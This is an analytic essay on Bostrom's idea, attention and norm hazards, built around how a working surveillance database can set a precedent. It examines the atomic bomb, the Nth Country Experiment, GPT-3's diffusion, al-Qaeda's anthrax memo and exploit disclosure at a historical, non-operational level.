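# Idea hazards, attention hazards and norm hazards: how a working system becomes a harmful precedent

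## Information hazards and the argument about a government database

An information hazard is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named and classified these risks. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard, for example, and a film review that gives away the ending is a spoiler hazard. His categories of idea hazard, attention hazard and norm hazard help explain how a system that works exactly as intended, and that nobody misuses, can still cause harm because other people learn from its existence.

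Bostrom imagines a state that plans to collect vast quantities of information about its citizens in a database, and a privacy advocate who objects. Besides the obvious risks that the database might malfunction or be hacked, Bostrom lists three worries that the advocate could still have if it were certain to "perform to specification".

A working database makes it easier for the government that builds it to watch its people. If that government ever decides that it must, it can use what it finds against those it considers undesirable or disloyal.

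Even if this government deserves complete trust, a later one will inherit its database. Bostrom extends the point to private firms such as Google, and asks how useful their records would be to a twenty-first-century Stalin. The security service could search emails and search-engine queries from before the dictator came to power, when his enemies had no reason to be careful. Bostrom returns to the problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers mass surveillance as a defence against technologies that would let small groups kill millions. He concedes that a state which builds such a system and leaves it on standby has built "turnkey totalitarianism", even if it never intends to use it. He also suggests a partial safeguard he calls structured transparency, in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates and each decision-maker sees only the information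 the task requires.

The remaining worry is that some "more pernicious government elsewhere" may find in the database an "inspiring precedent", or a "justification", for building its own and using it for bad ends. This could happen even if the original database never hurts anyone, its operators obey the law, and its home government never falls into the wrong hands. The harm would occur in a country whose people had no say over the first database. Structured transparency doesn't prevent this, since the foreign government can copy the database and leave out the independent parties. Nor does destroying the database later, because, as Bostrom wrote of technology in general, "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." A government that fears its successors can wipe the disks before it leaves office, but other governments will still have what they learned from the database.

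Idea, attention and norm hazards explain this worry about copying. The known, working database is a precedent, the government that created it is the first builder, and a government that builds something comparable afterwards is a later builder.

Bostrom classes the whole passage as an information infrastructure misuse hazard, which suits the worry about copying rather badly. He defines this hazard as the risk that a system, "while functioning according to specifications, will service some harmful purpose" by providing useful infrastructure for it. (Its counterpart, the information infrastructure failure hazard, covers breakdowns and cyber attacks.) The definition covers a government that builds a database and uses it against its own citizens, and a bad successor that does the same. It does not cover a foreign government that later builds its own database, because the first database serves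 no harmful purpose of that government's. The dangerous information is also different. When a government abuses its own database, the danger lies in the records, whereas the danger of copying lies in the facts that the database exists, that it works, and that a respectable state runs it.

### What the definition takes in and leaves out

Under Bostrom's definition, true information is hazardous if its spread could do harm directly or help somebody else to do harm, and the risk exists even before anyone has passed the information on. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* applies this definition to biosecurity, where the greatest concern is increasingly biological information rather than physical materials.

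Bostrom restricts information hazards to true information partly for convenience. He thinks the harms of falsehood are mostly obvious, as when someone wrongly believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe, and he wants to draw attention to harms that people overlook. He also excludes harms caused by commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because they have little to do with what anyone learns.

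The restriction to true information matters more for the database, because correction is a remedy only for false beliefs. If a foreign minister wrongly believes that a neighbour's database works, an accurate report may be enough to put the minister off, but if the database does work, there is no error to correct. In Bostrom's example, the later builder learns that the database runs and that a government with a decent reputation chose to build it. Both facts are true, though the builder may be quite wrong to conclude from them that its own database would be acceptable. A government that boasts about a database that doesn't work could also inspire imitators, who might do just as much damage, but to the extent that the boast misled them, this would not be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

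The research organisation Convergence Analysis has tried to correct two other misunderstandings of the term. First, a hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever occurs. A paper on a plausibly dangerous technology counts even if the technology turns out to be safe. There must, however, be a specific reason to expect harm. Where there is only a general suspicion, Convergence Analysis prefers the term "potential information hazard", since otherwise the label would apply to all of biological research. Second, the term also covers information that harms people who don't know it. A spoiler harms the person who learns it, but when a database is copied, the later builder gains from the knowledge and the citizens who suffer may never have heard of the original.

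Bostrom also excludes rightful harm. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding and arrest him, the information has harmed the criminal, but Bostrom holds that the possibility of a good outcome should not count as a risk. He adds that it is still an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. The concept therefore depends on a moral judgement, and on who makes it. Most people would see a hazard in the precedent if a foreign secret police copied the database to catch dissidents, but not if a foreign tax office copied it to catch tax evaders. Yet the secret police would describe the dissidents much as the tax office describes the evaders. Bostrom avoids this difficulty in his example by calling the later builder "pernicious" and its ends "nefarious". Real later builders seldom present themselves that way, so anyone who applies the category to an actual database has to argue that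 the later builder's ends are bad.

### Six modes of transfer and a list of effects

Bostrom classifies information hazards in two ways. The first is by the form in which the information passes from one party to another, and he lists six of these "modes of transfer".

- **Data hazard.** Specific details create the risk, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
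- **Idea hazard.** A general idea is enough to create a risk once it spreads, "even without a data-rich detailed specification". The idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible makes it likelier that someone else will succeed in building it.
- **Attention hazard.** The "mere drawing of attention" to ideas or data that are "particularly potent or relevant" increases risk, "even when these ideas or data are already 'known'". Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and public concern about one of them shortens the search.
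- **Template hazard.** People or organisations imitate a model, such as a rival firm's internal structure or a bad role model, sometimes without noticing that they are doing so.
- **Signaling hazard.** An act or statement reveals something about whoever performs it, as when serious academics avoid a topic because working on it would make them look like cranks.
- **Evocation hazard.** The manner of presentation does the damage, since a vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry account of the same event would leave alone.

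The second list classifies hazards by effect, meaning what the information damages or how the damage comes about. Bostrom combines it with the list of modes to get a finer classification, so the same hazard has a place in both lists.

| Group of effects | Hazards that Bostrom puts in it |
|---|---|
| Adversarial risks | Competitiveness hazard: a rival gains strength from information. Subtypes: enemy hazard (the rival is an enemy, who becomes more dangerous), intellectual property hazard (another firm gets hold of a firm's know-how), commitment hazard (learning something makes one's own commitments less credible), knowing-too-much hazard (knowledge makes its holder a target) |
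| Risks to social organisation and markets | Norm hazard: information upsets the shared expectations behind a useful norm. Subtypes: information asymmetry hazard (one side of a deal knows more and the market fails), unveiling hazard (people lose the shared ignorance that kept a market or policy going), recognition hazard (open acknowledgement ruins a useful pretence) |
| Risks of irrationality and error | Ideological hazard (an idea combines with false beliefs or partial knowledge and misleads), distraction and temptation hazards, role model hazard (a bad example corrupts), biasing hazard (information feeds a bias), de-biasing hazard (information removes a bias that was useful), neuropsychological hazard (information harms the mind because of how brains are built), information-burying hazard (irrelevant material hides what matters) |
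| Risks to valuable states and activities | Psychological reaction hazard (information causes sadness or another bad reaction), with disappointment, spoiler and mindset hazards as subtypes; belief-constituted value hazard (the knowledge is itself a loss of well-being); embarrassment hazard, which mixes several types |
| Risks from information technology systems | Information system hazard (inputs or interactions make a system behave badly), with infrastructure failure, infrastructure misuse and artificial intelligence hazards (the last being threats from a program's own cognitive abilities) as subtypes |
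| Risks from development | Development hazard: progress in a field creates capabilities that have bad consequences |

Norm hazard therefore belongs to the list of effects. Bostrom has in mind norms that work only while many people expect the same behaviour of each other, and the hazard arises when information "could disrupt these expectations for the worse". One of his examples is honesty in public life, which benefits the honest person only where people expect it of each other and otherwise makes a fool of them. He also remarks in passing that people sometimes object to a judicial decision because of the legal precedent it would set. This remark is about the closest his account of norm hazard comes to the database case, in which a foreign government cites an existing system as its justification.

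Idea hazard and attention hazard, by contrast, describe how information travels. This is easy to miss in the database passage, where Bostrom names all three together as if they stood side by side. They do not compete for the same cases. When legislators abroad learn that a well-regarded democracy keeps a file on every citizen, the information reaches them as a general idea, and the effect may be that they revise their view of what a government is entitled to do. That would be an idea hazard by mode and a norm hazard by effect, arising from a single piece of news. (Later classifications draw some of these lines elsewhere.)

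Other names besides these three may also apply. Bostrom does not mention template hazard in the passage, but a later builder that wants a "comparable system" might well copy the first builder's agencies and procedures as well as its general idea. Signaling could also be relevant, since choosing to build a database reveals something about the kind of government that built it.

### How much of the argument Bostrom supplies

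Bostrom gives the worry about copying little weight. It takes up about forty words of a 36-page article, in the second half of a sentence that begins with inheritance. He puts the hazard types in brackets, each with a "cf.", which suggests a comparison without asserting that an inspiring precedent is an idea hazard or an attention hazard. He presents copying as something that "one might fear", within an objection that a privacy advocate might make. The wording is the same in a draft he dated 2009, so he did not develop the argument further before publication.

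The argument has fairly large gaps. Bostrom's best illustration of an idea hazard is the atomic bomb, because before the first test there was real doubt about whether such a thing could exist. It is much less clear what a government that already has computers and filing cabinets would learn from the news that another government has combined the two. Perhaps it always knew that a national database was possible but had never given it much thought. Attention hazard would then be the better name, but someone would have to explain why a determined government would overlook an option so plainly in its interest. The norm hazard is also puzzling, because a government with nefarious ends seems unlikely to wait for a justification. One answer is that the justification is meant for other people whose resistance could cause it serious trouble, such as judges, officials or foreign allies. Bostrom does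 not give that answer or any other, so the mechanisms have to come from elsewhere, along with evidence that governments learn from each other in these ways.

He catalogues the ways in which information can do harm, but does not estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. He says that anyone who wants to draw policy conclusions would have to do both. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist. The database passage therefore describes a possible harm of unknown size, and is not an argument that a government should refuse to build the database.

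The harm from copying depends heavily on what the later builder would have done anyway. If it would have built the same database in the same year without the example, the precedent did no harm. The precedent could even reduce harm. Bostrom, writing in 2019 about the risk of totalitarianism, pointed out that a well-intentioned surveillance project begun in calm times might reduce that risk by pre-empting a more dangerous one that a government would otherwise start in a crisis. He had in mind projects that replace one another, and one country's careful database need not stop a foreign government from building a careless one. But the foreign government might copy the careful version, including its safeguards, when it would otherwise have designed something worse.

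## Idea hazard: learning that something can be built

Suppose a defence ministry has wondered for years whether a certain machine is possible. Its engineers disagree, and the treasury refuses to pay for what may be a dead end. Then a foreign laboratory gets one working. This settles the engineers' argument, and the ministry decides the project is worth funding. Its own staff then work out the details. They may end up with a rather different machine, since all they have learned from the laboratory is that such a machine can be built.

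### When a demonstration changes the decision

A simple inequality describes the ministry's choice. It should build when

P(feasible) × P(success if feasible) × value > cost.

P(feasible) is the ministry's own estimate of the chance that anyone could make the machine. P(success if feasible) is the chance that this ministry, with its own people and equipment, would succeed in making it. Value is what a finished machine would be worth to the ministry, in the same units as the cost.

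Suppose the ministry estimates a 0.25 probability that the machine is feasible, a 0.8 probability that it can build the machine if so, and a value of 100 if it succeeds. The project's expected value is 0.25 × 0.8 × 100 = 20, which is less than its cost of 40, so the ministry doesn't start. After the foreign demonstration, the probability of feasibility is 1 and the expected value is 1 × 0.8 × 100 = 80, twice the cost. The ministry now starts the project, although its engineers' skill and the machine's cost haven't changed.

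With these figures, the project breaks even at a feasibility estimate of 40 ÷ (0.8 × 100) = 0.5. A demonstration changes the decision only if the builder's initial estimate is below the break-even point and that point is below 1. Small changes to the figures can therefore leave the demonstration with no effect.

| Builder | Worth before | Worth after | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful but able (0.25 feasible, 0.8 success) | 20 | 80 | 40 | Starts because of the demonstration |
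| Already convinced (0.9 feasible, 0.8 success) | 72 | 80 | 40 | Was building anyway |
| Short of skill (0.25 feasible, 0.3 success) | 7.5 | 30 | 40 | Still doesn't build |
| Short of money, so that funds cost it more (0.25 feasible, 0.8 success) | 20 | 80 | 90 | Still doesn't build |

Even inconclusive news can make a project worthwhile. A rumour that raises the first builder's estimate in the table from 0.25 to 0.55 makes its project worth 44.

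The inequality exaggerates the effect of a demonstration because it leaves out options between building the machine and doing nothing. A real ministry could pay for a small study first. If a study costing 5 would settle whether the machine is possible, the ministry has a 0.25 chance of learning that it is and going on to gain 80 − 40 = 40. The study's expected value is 10, twice its price, so the ministry should commission it without waiting for a foreign success. A foreign success would then save only the price of the study and the time it takes. Idea hazard is therefore most serious where the only way to find out whether something works is to build it at full scale.

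Real demonstrations also tend to reveal more than the fact that something can be built. People see what it is good for, which may make them value it more, and they may guess which approach worked, which raises their own chance of success. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of learning only that it can be built.

With the government database, the main doubts are probably whether local officials would keep the files accurate and whether the police would find them useful, rather than whether the computers would work. A working database abroad can settle these doubts, at least for a government that thinks its own officials are much like the foreign ones. If a government had no such doubts, its P(feasible) was already close to 1, and any harm from the precedent must come about another way.

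### The atomic bomb as an existence proof

In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared the scientist to a codebreaker. The most useful thing a codebreaker can know is that a message is not gibberish, because opponents mix in meaningless strings to waste the codebreaker's time. A nuclear physicist similarly needs to know whether a problem can be solved. Wiener thought the bare fact that atomic explosives existed was "the largest single item of information" the United States could reveal about them. Scientists who know that a problem has an answer approach it quite differently, and he estimated that they were already "some fifty per cent" of the way there. He concluded that the possibility of the bomb was the one secret the United States might have kept, and that it had given this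 secret to every potential enemy. Others would need "merely a few years anywhere in the world" to follow.

Wiener gives no measurement to support the fifty per cent, which is best read as a figure of speech. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, but this supports him less than it seems to, because a small Soviet project was under way by 1943, two years before anybody had exploded a bomb. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov, then on military service, looked through foreign journals and noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet physicists do the same. Soviet agents had by then sent Moscow the findings of a British committee that thought a uranium bomb feasible.

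Flerov had no existence proof, only evidence more like the rumour that raises an estimate from 0.25 to 0.55, and he got it from the secrecy that was meant to keep it from him. Bostrom warns that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable, and Flerov's letter is a very clear example. The letter also counts against Wiener's belief that the United States could have kept the possibility of the bomb to itself.

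Espionage complicates the case further. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon, and the device the Soviets tested in 1949 closely followed the American design. Fuchs's description was a data hazard, so the Soviet test can't show how quickly a rival would have built a bomb knowing only that one was possible.

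Hiroshima did have a large effect in Moscow. Within weeks Stalin had greatly expanded the project and set up a powerful new committee to run it. He may have done so because the last doubts about feasibility had gone, or because he had now seen what the weapon could do and who possessed it. Under the second explanation, he acted because the value in the inequality rose, not because P(feasible) did. Both rose on the same day, and it is hard to see how a historian could separate their effects.

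The later history of the bomb suggests that Wiener claimed too much. After August 1945 every government knew that an atomic bomb worked, yet France became only the fourth nuclear power when it tested one in early 1960 (National Security Archive, 2025). In 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but that did not happen. Most governments knew a bomb could be built but lacked the skill, the money or the desire to build one.

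### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to find out how hard it would be for a country without nuclear weapons to design a bomb. American analysts called the next, unknown nuclear power the "Nth country". Under the rules described in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967), a few capable physicists who knew nothing of weapons work were to use only unclassified sources to produce a credible design with a militarily significant yield.

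David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began working half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined them full-time in March 1965. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion, in which explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction.

When the three wanted an experiment done, they described it in a memo, and a committee of senior Livermore staff worked out what the result would have been. The committee allowed no conversation about the work because it feared what the National Security Archive quotes as "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". This guarded against a small-scale idea hazard, since a newcomer could infer from a weapons designer's look of surprise, without any data, that an approach was worth pursuing. The physicists also recorded every accidental hint.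 A colleague once remarked to Dobson that the surprising thing about thermonuclear weapons was the importance of radiation, and Dobson cut him off and left. He later judged the leak minor because published books made the same point.

They chose to design a plutonium implosion bomb, partly because it was the harder and more interesting problem, and wrote that they could have finished a simpler uranium design much sooner. They completed a first design by December 1965 and a final one in 1966. The experiment ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. Frank counted three man-years of work over two and a half years.

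Whether the design would have worked is disputed. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, noted that government censors had removed the conclusions from the released report. In what survived, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design thought that confidence in its expected yield was unwarranted. The best evidence in its favour was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that a senior colleague had told him the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein concluded that nobody outside the laboratory had any evidence of success, and guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most.

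Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 weaken his objection. A State Department official who had attended a briefing wrote that the three "succeeded in achieving a workable nuclear weapons design", and Livermore's briefers treated the success as an unclassified fact. These are official statements from the 1960s, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But they give no yield, so Wellerstein's guess about the size of the explosion could still be right.

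Even a complete success would reveal little about idea hazard by itself, because the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of published research. The designers compared themselves with the wartime Los Alamos team, which had more people and more experience. They wrote that their own advantages were "knowing that a bomb could be built" and a large literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors that had appeared since 1945. Separating the two would have required a second team with the same literature but no knowledge of Hiroshima, and by 1964 no such physicists existed. Selden came close to the question when he wrote that perhaps the most important thing he brought to the work was a belief about designing nuclear explosives, but the released copy breaks off before he explains the belief.

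The three physicists were as certain that hydrogen bombs worked as they were about fission bombs, because the great powers had been testing both for years. They finished a design for a fission bomb but, according to the report, saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". They added that they had felt much the same about fission early on, so more study might have changed their minds. Still, knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built does not seem to have taken them halfway to designing one.

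The experiment also left out most of the expense. Its rules required the designers to assume that any material could be made in any shape. A real Nth country would have had to produce the plutonium, and an appendix to the report estimated that the plant would cost around $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The necessary skill was also scarce. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the Livermore speaker suggested that they could not, and ranked these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

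### How GPT-3 spread

Later builders of large language models differed more clearly in what they lacked. In May 2020, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a text-prediction model trained with an unusually large amount of computing power. It did not release the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, so it had published the idea but withheld the data. Some researchers who worried about the risks thought the paper was more dangerous than the weights, because it showed others how much a developer could gain from scale alone.

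In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier examined nine language models, including GPT-3. He estimated the computing power, cost and team size behind each, and asked people who had trained such models what had helped or hindered them. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory, had a better model within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. Meta made the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3, which took 23 months. Getting enough computing power was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the factor that sped developers up most, ahead of donated computing power and free software for training large models.

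His finding about DeepMind and Google's own laboratories bears most directly on idea hazard. They already had the engineers, the data and the machines. In his judgement, they were held back because they had not grasped how useful such models would be, or how predictably the models would improve with scale. They match the doubtful but able builder in the table. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, was already convinced and set out to copy GPT-3 openly, but it never got enough computing power to train a model of that size.

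Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, guesses that knowledge of GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to eighteen months. The evidence for this is thin. He uses trends in computing power and one researcher's remark to estimate that GPT-3 arrived about eleven months earlier than people in the field would have expected. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that the laboratory had already begun to scale up its models, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

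Cottier says he cannot tell whether inside knowledge, the paper or the later excitement was decisive. Public interest surged only when people with access to GPT-3 began posting examples of what it could do. The paper was already public by then, so attention hazard may account for some of the effect.

Developers now catch up much faster. Cottier's 23 months was also how long it took for someone to release the weights of a model as good as GPT-3. The research organisation Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best models with public weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or six months by a stricter test. The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, and a British government institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching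 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

These figures are not strictly comparable with Cottier's, because Epoch averages across many models using a composite score, while he timed the copying of a single model. Epoch also thinks its four-month figure may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their best systems. Even so, differences in method cannot easily explain such a large fall from 23 months.

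The shorter lags more likely reflect money, experience and shared methods than a growing idea hazard. Those factors belong to the other terms of the inequality. GPT-3 had an effect because capable laboratories doubted that scale was worth the money. Few developers still have that doubt, so a new model probably does little to change their estimate of feasibility.

### Simultaneous invention

One objection is that somebody else would have built the thing anyway. Newton and Leibniz both arrived at the calculus, and Darwin and Wallace at natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. By 1943 scientists in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all looked into a uranium bomb without a demonstration to prompt them. Wiener gives a smaller example from his own war work, in which an integral equation he had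 helped to solve turned up in three unconnected military projects. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries to make the solution available to all of them. If the necessary knowledge is already widely available, the first builder reveals very little by succeeding.

The famous coincidences are a biased sample, though, because people remember the inventions that two rivals made at once and keep no list of those for which no rival appeared for twenty years. The wartime bomb projects are better evidence, but they mostly show that many scientists can have the same idea. Only the United States, with British and Canadian help, paid to carry it through during the war. A country could afford to have a few physicists study uranium even when the odds were poor, much as the ministry might commission a cheap study. An estimate of feasibility counted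 for much more in deciding whether to pay for factories to make bomb material.

Cottier doubts that simultaneous discovery played much part in the case of GPT-3. He thinks that without the published papers, another developer would have needed about six months to reach the same point. This is the same guess he uses for how far GPT-3 sped up its rivals, so it adds no independent support. People at OpenAI were less sure of their lead. One senior member described the strain of holding the paper back for months while another group might publish first.

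Cottier attributes OpenAI's lead mostly to its willingness to spend more on computing power than others would. This suggests one reason demonstrations can matter even when knowledge is widely shared. The first builder is often the one most optimistic about the project or least troubled by the chance of failure. Its rivals may know just as much but be less confident that the project will work, and a visible success gives them that confidence.

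A defender of the idea hazard can also accept that someone else would have found the idea eventually, and reply that the date still matters. Wiener's three projects all reached their solution, but he estimated that their separation delayed them by at least six months to a year. Bostrom makes a similar point about arms races. He argues that a country far ahead in conventional weapons may harm itself by inventing the fission bomb long before its enemies could have. They will learn from it and follow, and both sides will reach a more destructive kind of war sooner than they had to. Advancing faster may not even lengthen the lead, because secrets may leak more quickly as the gap widens. He suggests that a leader who wants to stay ahead for as long as possible might advance at the slowest pace that keeps an acceptable lead.

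How much a change of date matters depends on what would have happened in the meantime. If a precedent leads a foreign government to build an oppressive database two years earlier than it otherwise would have, and the government would have kept it for decades either way, the precedent has added two years of harm. If that government would have fallen within those two years and its successor would not have wanted the database, the database exists only because of the precedent. If a third country was going to unveil a similar system within a few months, the first builder's decision makes hardly any difference.

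## Attention hazard: making a known possibility stand out

A government may be sure that it could keep a file on every citizen but never have considered doing so. News of a foreign database is then an attention hazard, because it may bring the idea to a minister's attention even though it doesn't change how feasible the government thinks it is.

Bostrom traces the danger to the "vast search task" facing anyone who wants to do harm. If a country's officials constantly discuss the threat of viral weapons and say much less about explosives or chemical weapons, an enemy can infer where to look. The more accurately the officials identify their country's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy who overhears them.

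### The arithmetic of a search

Suppose a searcher has 1,000 options, exactly one of which works, and can only find it by trying them. If the searcher tries them in random order without repeats, the workable option is equally likely to be in any position, so finding it takes 500.5 tries on average. If somebody then publishes a list of 20 options that includes the workable one, searching the list takes 10.5 tries on average. The list only gives the searcher an order in which to try the options, and contains no new fact about how any of them works.

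The difference matters most to a searcher with limited resources. Someone who can make only 20 tries has a 2 per cent chance of success without the list and is certain to succeed with it.

Published lists are often wrong, of course. Let *q* be the probability that the list contains the workable option, and suppose the searcher tries everything on the list before moving on to the rest. If the list is wrong, the searcher wastes 20 tries and then needs 490.5 more on average to find the answer among the other 980 options. The expected number of tries is therefore

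10.5*q* + 510.5(1 − *q*) = 510.5 − 500*q*.

A random list would have a *q* of 0.02, which gives 500.5 tries, the same as having no list. Any list better than chance helps, and a completely wrong one adds only ten tries on average. But this assumes that the searcher gives up on a bad list and has the resources to continue. If each try takes a year, a wrong list may use up all of the searcher's resources.

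| Situation | Average tries without the published list | Average tries with it |
|---|---|---|
| One option works and is on the list | 500.5 | 10.5 |
| One option works and has an even chance of being on the list | 500.5 | 260.5 |
| One option works and is not on the list | 500.5 | 510.5 |
| The searcher already had the same, correct list | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 50 options work, including all 20 on the list | 19.6 | 1 |

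Drawing attention to a list of options therefore does the most damage when workable options are rare, the list is good, and the searcher had no list before. It matters little when harm is easy to cause, because the searcher would soon have found a way without help.

A ministry's senior staff can seriously consider only a few proposals a year. This is one reason a determined government might overlook a database that would serve it well. The explanation is less convincing for surveillance than for most policies, since police forces tend to ask for more records without any prompting from abroad. Where they do, the idea is already on the government's agenda, and a foreign example would probably draw its attention only to a particular design, such as joining tax, health and police files under a single number.

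### Why a running system stands out

Officials, consultants and academics write far more proposals than anyone reads, and most come to nothing. If there are 1,000 proposals for new government systems and 20 of them are in operation somewhere, the systems in operation are already a list of 20. It is probably better than a random list, because in each case some government thought the system worth paying for. (A running system also proves that the thing is possible, which is the idea hazard.)

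A working system also keeps giving people reasons to discuss it. A proposal may make the news once, when it is published. A working database has an annual budget, contractors who would like to sell it again, and perhaps a court case or a leak. Hostile coverage can be as informative as praise. If campaigners sue because the database lets the police trace anyone within minutes, a foreign official who reads about the case learns what the database can do.

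### The al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, needed to replace a smashed laptop. He paid $1,100 for two computers, which turned out to come from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul. According to ArtsJournal (2004), thieves had taken them the night before the city fell, and Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one. In a 2004 article in *The Atlantic*, Cullison described what he found on them.

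One of the files was a message that al-Zawahiri sent to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. He had been reading about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked these very dangerous weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them" with its constant worrying about how simple they were to make. Pita and Gunaratna, in *Revisiting Al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* (2009), suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

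Al-Zawahiri's account clearly describes an attention hazard from the viewpoint of someone who meant to do harm, but it is open to doubt as an explanation of al-Qaeda's motives. Pita and Gunaratna note that the organisation al-Qaeda set up in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction, and that bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) also attributes the weapons work to a longstanding ambition. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced al-Qaeda's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. If Tenet was right, al-Qaeda's attention was drawn by a working example rather than by American warnings. Al-Zawahiri may also have had a reason to emphasise the warnings, since he was trying to interest a colleague in a project and the enemy's fear of a weapon is a good argument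 for acquiring it.

The warnings may have moved biological weapons up a list that al-Qaeda was already considering, though they probably didn't create its wish for terrible weapons. The search model requires only that change in ranking.

Al-Qaeda got little from the project, which began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. He worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001, and the Malaysian authorities arrested him that December. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission on American intelligence, reviewed the evidence. Its *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* confirmed that the group had no large-scale biological capability, although its programme was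 more advanced than analysts had believed. Some intelligence indicated that al-Qaeda had grown the agent it most wanted, but the commission was unsure how reliable this was.

The warnings that had impressed al-Zawahiri made the work sound easier than it was. Pita and Gunaratna point out that even the American and Soviet state programmes, with their large teams of specialists, ran into serious failures. In the search model's terms, American officials had added to the list an option that did not work for this searcher, who spent more than two years on it. To the extent that he was attracted by a false belief that the work would be easy, the case falls outside Bostrom's definition. But nobody could have counted on this outcome in 1997, and it was the invasion that interrupted the work.

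### Software flaws before and after disclosure

The memo is one man's account of his own motives, but computer security has counts of attacks. Attackers sometimes discover a flaw in a program and use it secretly until somebody notices and announces it. Attacks before the announcement are called zero-day attacks, and code that takes advantage of a flaw is called an exploit.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, compared attacks on software flaws before and after the flaws were publicly disclosed. Symantec, the antivirus company where they worked, had records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded since 2008. They searched these records for the first appearance of malicious files that Symantec had later linked to known flaws. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. For 15 of these flaws, the attacks before disclosure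 reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The method exaggerates the rise somewhat. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Symantec generally wrote the detection signatures only after a flaw became public. This change in counting could perhaps explain a doubling, but it is much less likely to explain an increase of several thousand times.

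A larger difficulty is that disclosure supplies detail as well as attention. The announcement describes the flaw, the repair shows what was wrong with the program, and researchers may publish a working exploit. Bilge and Dumitras found the date of a public exploit for only four of their 18 flaws, and all four dates were within a day of disclosure. Their figures therefore can't show how much of the rise came from attention alone. The number of different malicious files also grew enormously, which they attributed mostly to "the extensive re-use of field-proven exploits". This is some evidence that a working example attracts copying, although anyone who copies an exploit is using the data in it as well as responding to the attention it received.

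Cases in which detail and attention arrive at different times would help separate their effects, and such cases are common. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws whose repairs were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For 97.1 per cent of them, developers had posted the repair before the official announcement, by a median of 18 days. A skilled reader can often work out a flaw from its repair, so much of the detail is public for over two weeks while few people are looking. If attacks rose only on the day of the announcement, attention would be a strong candidate for the cause. But *PoCEvolve* did not count attacks, and the announcement often comes with a fuller description, so the added detail could also explain such a rise.

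Attention to a flaw sometimes comes before a public exploit for it. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) looked at serious flaws that have a public exploit and that attackers are known to have used. The public exploit appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure, so attackers who struck sooner must usually have had their own code. This delay varies a great deal. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises an earlier survey of 3,164 flaws, in which the median was 2 days and the mean 91.

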